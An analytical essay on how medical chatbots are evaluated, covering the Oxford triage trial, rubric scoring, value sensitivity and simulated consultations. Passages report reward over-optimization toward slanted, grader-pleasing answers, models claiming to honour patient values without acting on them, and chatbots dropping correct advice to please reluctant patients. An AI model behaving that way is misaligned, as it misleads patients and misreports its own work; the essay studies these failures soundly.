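Rubrics have an advantage over IPDAS because physicians can tailor them to a particular question. An IPDAS rater checks whether an aid gives probabilities, while a physician's rubric can require the correct one. If physicians keep the rubric up to date, an answer with outdated facts should lose points, whereas an outdated decision aid can keep its IPDAS score.

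A rubric grades only an AI system's answer, and nobody has to use that answer to make a decision, so the score doesn't measure what a reader understood or did next. A clear answer and a confusing one can contain the same facts and earn the same points. Criteria on plain language help only a little because, as Ye and colleagues point out, readability formulas mostly measure surface difficulty, not comprehension.

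The grader is often another language model, because physicians can't read many thousands of answers. Ye and colleagues report that such graders agree fairly well with people on average, but tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own, and their scores can depend on the order in which the answers are presented. Human raters can also skew a decision aid's scores by being too strict or too generous. But developers can train a language model on the grader's scores, and the model will then learn the grader's biases.

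### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The participants were 1,298 people in Britain, according to *Study* (2026), a Reuters report on Newsmax. The team randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* lists the three models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

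Each participant read a scenario that included a person's symptoms, medical history and details of their life, then had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as see a GP or go to an emergency department. The doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
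|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right next step at least as often as people with a chatbot, and they were better at identifying the condition. Science News reports that over 40% of those who used search tools identified it correctly, and quotes Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, as saying that the difference was statistically meaningful.

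The second column probably matters more to a patient than the first, although the drop of 60 percentage points in the first drew most of the attention. Someone who goes to hospital with a mistaken idea of their condition can still get the right diagnosis there. The drop in the second column was only 12 points, mainly because the models did badly even when they had the whole scenario. If every participant had received and followed the advice the models gave on their own, almost half would still have made the wrong choice.

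Test scores may still be useful for comparing chatbots despite both drops. Suppose one model gets 95% of scenarios right by itself and another gets 85%, while their users get 35% and 30% right. The scores would greatly overstate how well users do with either model, but would still identify the better one. To find out whether scores do this in practice, researchers would need many models with a wide range of scores, and Bean's team had three. Their results therefore show a good deal about how far users fell short of the models but very little about b, the extra benefit to users for each additional point of score.

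### Where the information was lost

Participants had read the same scenarios that the models solved alone, so the facts were available to them. Most of the loss must have happened in the conversation or afterwards. It helps to separate three steps:

share of users who are right = share who give the chatbot enough information × share of those who get a correct reply × share of those who accept it.

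With invented figures of 60%, 90% and 65% for the three steps, about 35% of users would end up with the right answer. A perfect model would raise the middle figure to 100%, but the result to only 39%. Getting enough information from every user would raise the result to about 59%. The formula leaves out people who would have been right without any help. A test that gives a model the complete scenario measures only the middle step.

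All three steps went wrong at times in the Oxford trial. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones. About half the mistakes appeared to come from user errors like this one. Bean's team examined only around 30 conversations in detail, and if the estimate comes from those, the true share could easily be between a third and two thirds.

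In the second step, small changes in the user's wording could change the reply. Two participants described a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One said it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised urgent care. The other called it a terrible headache, and GPT-4o advised rest in a dark room. The second participant had mentioned the stiff neck, so it would be unfair to blame them for the mistake.

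Some participants also received a correct diagnosis and ignored it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) partly explains why, since the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations that users struggled to tell apart. *CARE-Bench* (2026) shows a May 2026 reply from a more recent model, ChatGPT-5.5, that contains the relevant medical content but gives mixed signals about what to do. A rubric with one point for mentioning home care and another for mentioning warning signs could give such a reply both points, although the user needs to know which applies.

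It is hard to say how much of this happens outside a study. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted by CNA Lifestyle, cautions that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently than about their own health. Real patients can feel where their pain is and have more reason to get the answer right, but they don't have the written list of relevant facts that the study gave its participants.

### Newer models

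The chatbots in the trial date from late 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company's current models are much better at health questions and roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If so, that should help with the first step. But these are the company's own figures, and they describe the models' replies, not what users decide.

Newer systems tested without users have had mixed results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses to 60 written cases, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it recommended an appointment a day or two later. *CARE-Bench* reports that the tool also advised too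 much care in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six other recent models on what appear to be the same 60 cases. They did considerably better, with 81.8% of their answers in the acceptable range. On versions of the cases rewritten in more natural language, four of the six scored 4 to 13 points lower when they answered in free text, which is what patients get, than when they had to use a set format. So a model's score depends on the answer format researchers require, even before a user is involved.

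The best evidence that chatbots can help comes from a trial in China with 2,400 adults who had no medical training. According to *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the researchers randomised participants to use either LungDiag, a chatbot for lung diseases, or ordinary web search with the AI features turned off. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI in respiratory disease prevention diagnosis and triage*, apparently the trial's registration, adds that experts wrote the scenarios used in the trial and that reviewers graded the answers without knowing who had used which tool.

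| Correct answers | LungDiag | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 70.0% | 55.4% |
| Diagnosis | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| How urgently care is needed | 53.4% | 47.1% |

LungDiag is built on GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, so its users did not do better because of a newer model. The specialist knowledge about lung diseases that its developers added could account for the result, as could the different scenarios, questions or participants. A score for the underlying model could not have predicted both outcomes, just as a score for the heart rhythm aid could not have predicted its very different effects in two trials.

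The two trials had more similar results on what users thought they should do next. LungDiag's advantage on this question was 6 points, compared with 27 for diagnosis, and almost half of its users still answered it incorrectly.

A limited search found no randomised trial in which members of the public used a model released in 2026, though it may have missed one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists a trial of the DeepSeek model as completed, but the search did not find its results. The trial's design is useful because it compares the answers of people using the model with their own first guesses and with the answers of people using a search engine, the model alone and doctors. Newer models have probably reduced some causes of the gap, but it is not yet known whether their users make better decisions.

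### Answers that mention a patient's values

The Oxford scenarios had right answers, unlike most decisions in earlier sections, where a good answer depends on what the patient cares about. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether giving a model this information changes its recommendation.

Basu used two cases drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort. Each case appeared 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with one, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. Four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) gave a recommendation each time and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. There were 104 trials in total, 96 of them with a stated preference.

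The models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values in all 96. Their recommendations moved much less consistently. Basu measured the movement as

sensitivity = |rating with the preference − rating without it| / 4,

where 4 is the distance from one end of the scale to the other. The averages ran from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points on the scale. (The paper's text also describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but its own index implies 13% to 27%.)

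A small average shift is not necessarily a fault. A patient who wants to make her own decisions has given no reason for more or less treatment. The scale also limits how far ratings can shift. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro gave an average rating of 2 when there was no preference, so a preference for less treatment could lower the average by at most 1 point, a sensitivity of 0.25.

The direction of the shift is more revealing. For eight of the 12 preferences, Basu had specified in advance whether the recommendation should become more or less aggressive. Each of the eight was tested in two cases, for 16 tests per model. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations moved in the expected direction in all 16, those of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 12 each, and Gemini 3 Pro's in 10.

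A criterion that gave a point for acknowledging the patient's values would therefore have given that point to every model, including the one that failed to move as expected in more than a third of the tests. This resembles the IPDAS item on values that all 21 breast cancer aids met. Such a criterion can be sensible and still not distinguish a system that uses the patient's values from one that only repeats them.

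Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. Requiring it to list the patient's values before it reasoned about treatment lowered the average shift from 0.167 to 0.146. Requiring it to score each treatment against several criteria raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%. This part of the study used only one case, so the first change is a total of one point on the scale across all 12 preferences, and the second is one more preference out of eight shifting as expected. Changes this small are not good evidence that either prompt helps or harms.

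The study ran each trial only once, the models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked whether a 4 meant more treatment than a 3. These limits make the study better evidence that models can acknowledge values without acting on them than of how often they do so.

### Full marks for a slanted answer

An answer can also meet every criterion and still steer the reader by what it emphasises. Suppose a man of 60 with no heart disease asks whether he should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In this invented example, 10 in 100 men like him will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years without the drug, compared with 7 in 100 with it. The drug causes muscle pain in 2 in 100. The rubric has five criteria worth 2 points each.

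| Criterion | Even answer | Slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names both options | Describes taking the drug and not taking it in a paragraph each | Describes taking the drug in four paragraphs and not taking it in the last sentence |
| Gives the benefit in numbers | 10 in 100 falls to 7 in 100 | Opens with "30% fewer heart attacks and strokes" and gives 10 and 7 in 100 further down |
| Gives the harm in numbers | 2 in 100, directly below the benefit | 2 in 100, in brackets, followed by "usually mild" |
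| States the uncertainty | The figures for benefit and harm are both estimates | The figure for muscle pain is an estimate |
| Asks what matters to him | Asks about taking a daily tablet and about the risk of a stroke | Asks what a stroke would mean for his family |

Both answers score 10 out of 10, and nothing in the slanted one is false. But some readers would remember "30%" and the question about their family. Suppose they then believe that the drug spares 9 men in 100 and causes muscle pain in 1. On the measure used earlier for the bowel cancer aid, their tilt is ln(9/3) − ln(1/2), or about 1.8 in favour of the drug, compared with 0 for a reader with accurate beliefs.

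Stricter criteria would catch some slanted answers. The rubric could require answers to give benefits and harms equal prominence, or to include a question about both sides of the decision. But physicians would have to foresee each way of slanting an answer, and a general criterion such as "the answer is balanced" leaves the judgement to the grader. As with decision aids, a balanced answer would still not guarantee that readers understood both sides, so someone would have to ask them what they believed after reading it.

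### Improving a system against its own rubric

Raters usually score a decision aid after its developers have written it. The developers may revise it to gain a few points, but they do this by hand and not very often. Developers of an AI model can use the score to train the model, through a form of reinforcement learning in which the score is the reward. The model produces several answers to a question, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many questions, features that earn points become more common, whether or not they help the reader.

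A third answer to the statin example illustrates how the score and the reader's understanding can diverge. It is short and plain but does not mention uncertainty. The last column is invented too.

| Answer | Rubric score | Readers who understand the benefit and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 | 70% |
| Slanted | 10 | 40% |
| Short and plain | 8 | 75% |

If the model starts out giving each answer a third of the time, the average score is 9.3 and about 62% of readers understand the choice. Training on the score removes the short answer, which raises the average score to 10 but lowers the share of readers who understand to 55%. The rubric doesn't favour the even answer over the slanted one. If the grader scores longer answers slightly higher and the slanted answer is longer, that answer could replace the even one, and the share would fall to 40%.

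With other figures the training would help. If only 30% of readers had understood the short answer, removing it would have raised the average from about 47% to 55%. What matters is how closely score and understanding go together among the answers that the model can produce. Suppose that both vary in the familiar bell shape and have a correlation of r. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers gives a score about 1.77 standard deviations above average, and the expected gain in understanding is

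r × 1.77 standard deviations.

If r is 0.5, understanding improves by 0.88 standard deviations, which would be a large gain. If r is 0.1, it improves by only 0.18, although the score rises by the same amount. If r were slightly negative, selection would make understanding worse.

Training can also change r itself, so a correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards. Writers who state how uncertain a figure is have usually looked at the evidence, so in ordinary answers such statements may go with accuracy. But once these statements earn points, a model can learn to add the same one to every answer, and its presence no longer indicates whether the rest of the answer is accurate. This is an example of what researchers call over-optimization, in which a score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving or begun to fall.

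Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, used a rubric to improve a chatbot that advises people with hearing problems, without changing the underlying model. The chatbot held two practice consultations with a simulated patient on each of 73 cases. After each consultation, an automatic grader scored the transcript on 21 items and extracted lessons from it. The useful lessons became 19 written rules, which the chatbot consulted in later conversations.

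The team then compared the chatbot with 17 practising audiologists on 58 new cases. Four other audiologists scored the transcripts on the same 21 items, without knowing which were the chatbot's. The chatbot averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the audiologists 2.96, and it scored higher in every case. Its leads were large on shared decision-making (1.72 points) and on helping the patient to act, with a written plan (1.92 points). It had no clear lead on avoiding made-up statements.

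Some of this improvement is probably real, because people did the final scoring, the cases were new, and some items are hard to satisfy with the right phrases alone. For example, both raters judged that the chatbot failed to refer a patient onward appropriately in one case, and that the audiologists failed to in 17. But the chatbot's rules came from practice on the same items used to score the comparison. A written plan also earns points whether or not a patient can follow it, and no real patients tried to follow these plans. Simulated patients may be easier to advise. Helen Salisbury notes in BMJ Future Health (2026) that chatbots reach the correct diagnosis much more often with simulated patients than with real people.

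In a smaller experiment, performance on a criterion improved without producing the result the criterion was meant to secure. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models four cases that begin with a vague message. In one, a patient who has been vomiting suspects food poisoning, and the patient's diabetes and skipped insulin injection emerge only later. Each model handled each case once without instructions and once with an instruction to ask about urgent signs before giving advice.

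| | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asked about long-term illness or medicines in the first reply to the vomiting patient | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The first three rows improved greatly, which was partly to be expected because the researchers had matched the instruction to the things they scored. Two of the three models still did not ask about the fact that changes the diagnosis, shown in the last row. They would have received full marks under a rubric that counted questions. The experiment included so few cases, each run once, that it can show that this happens but not how often.

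Neither team trained a model with the rubric as its reward. Reinforcement learning can search for ways to score points far more thoroughly than 19 rules or a short instruction can, so it could produce both larger real gains and more over-optimization. These two experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

### What a conversation adds

A chatbot's answer, like a leaflet, can satisfy a checklist and still leave the reader with a lopsided idea of the choice. But a leaflet presents the same text to everyone, while a chatbot can ask the man with the statin question what he already believes, explain only what he has misunderstood, and then ask him how many men in 100 the drug would help. If he answers 30, it can correct him. This ability could reduce the losses at both the first and the last step of the Oxford trial, but no checklist score for a fixed text measures it.

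Users seem to welcome a chatbot's questions about their situation. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks for details before it answers. In a blinded, randomised comparison, people rated it more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. Participants in the team's studies valued such questions even if they delayed the answer by several turns. These opinions about the conversation do not establish that people understood more.

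Google has tried its medical chatbot, AMIE, with patients who had booked an urgent primary care appointment. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations had to be stopped for safety, and that patients rated the chatbot highly for listening and explaining. Clinicians watched the conversations and every patient saw a doctor, so this was safer than using a chatbot alone at home. The reported results again cover safety and satisfaction.

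The ability to adapt can also make advice worse. *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes a British study of five free chatbots and seven fictional patients with signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. When the patient accepted the advice to see a doctor, the chatbots kept to it in all 350 conversations. When the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests, they kept to it in 225 of 350, or 64%. The figure was 32% for a patient who had already fallen asleep at the wheel. The medical facts were the same in both versions, and a leaflet would have given the same advice in each.

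This complicates what Basu measured. A good system should change its recommendation when a patient says she would accept some risk to avoid a burdensome treatment, because that is a value. It should not change its account of the danger when she says that falling asleep while driving is nothing serious, because that is a factual mistake. Patients often express a value and a factual mistake in the same sentence, so a rubric that rewards responsiveness could encourage a chatbot to give way on both, and one that rewards firmness could encourage it to ignore both.

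A single score is also harder to interpret when a chatbot adapts its answers to each user. The next patient will read the same leaflet that was scored, but a chatbot's score covers only one reply to one message, and the next reply can differ as much as it did for the two people with the bad headache. Researchers would have to score many conversations with many kinds of user, and report the worst scores as well as the average.

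Some studies have begun to check whether people understand AI systems' answers. Apple will use ratings and occasional surveys to do this for its health app, according to WOKV's *Apple launches an AI health tool as part of a research study*. It would be better to use test questions that show which option people's errors favour, like those proposed for the bowel cancer aid.

To test directly whether rubric scores predict outcomes, researchers could randomise real users to two versions of the same chatbot that differ in their scores. They could use the hearing chatbot with and without its 19 rules, because the rules contributed most to its score. If 44% of users chose the right next step with the lower-scoring version, as in the Oxford trial, the study would need about 1,080 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%.
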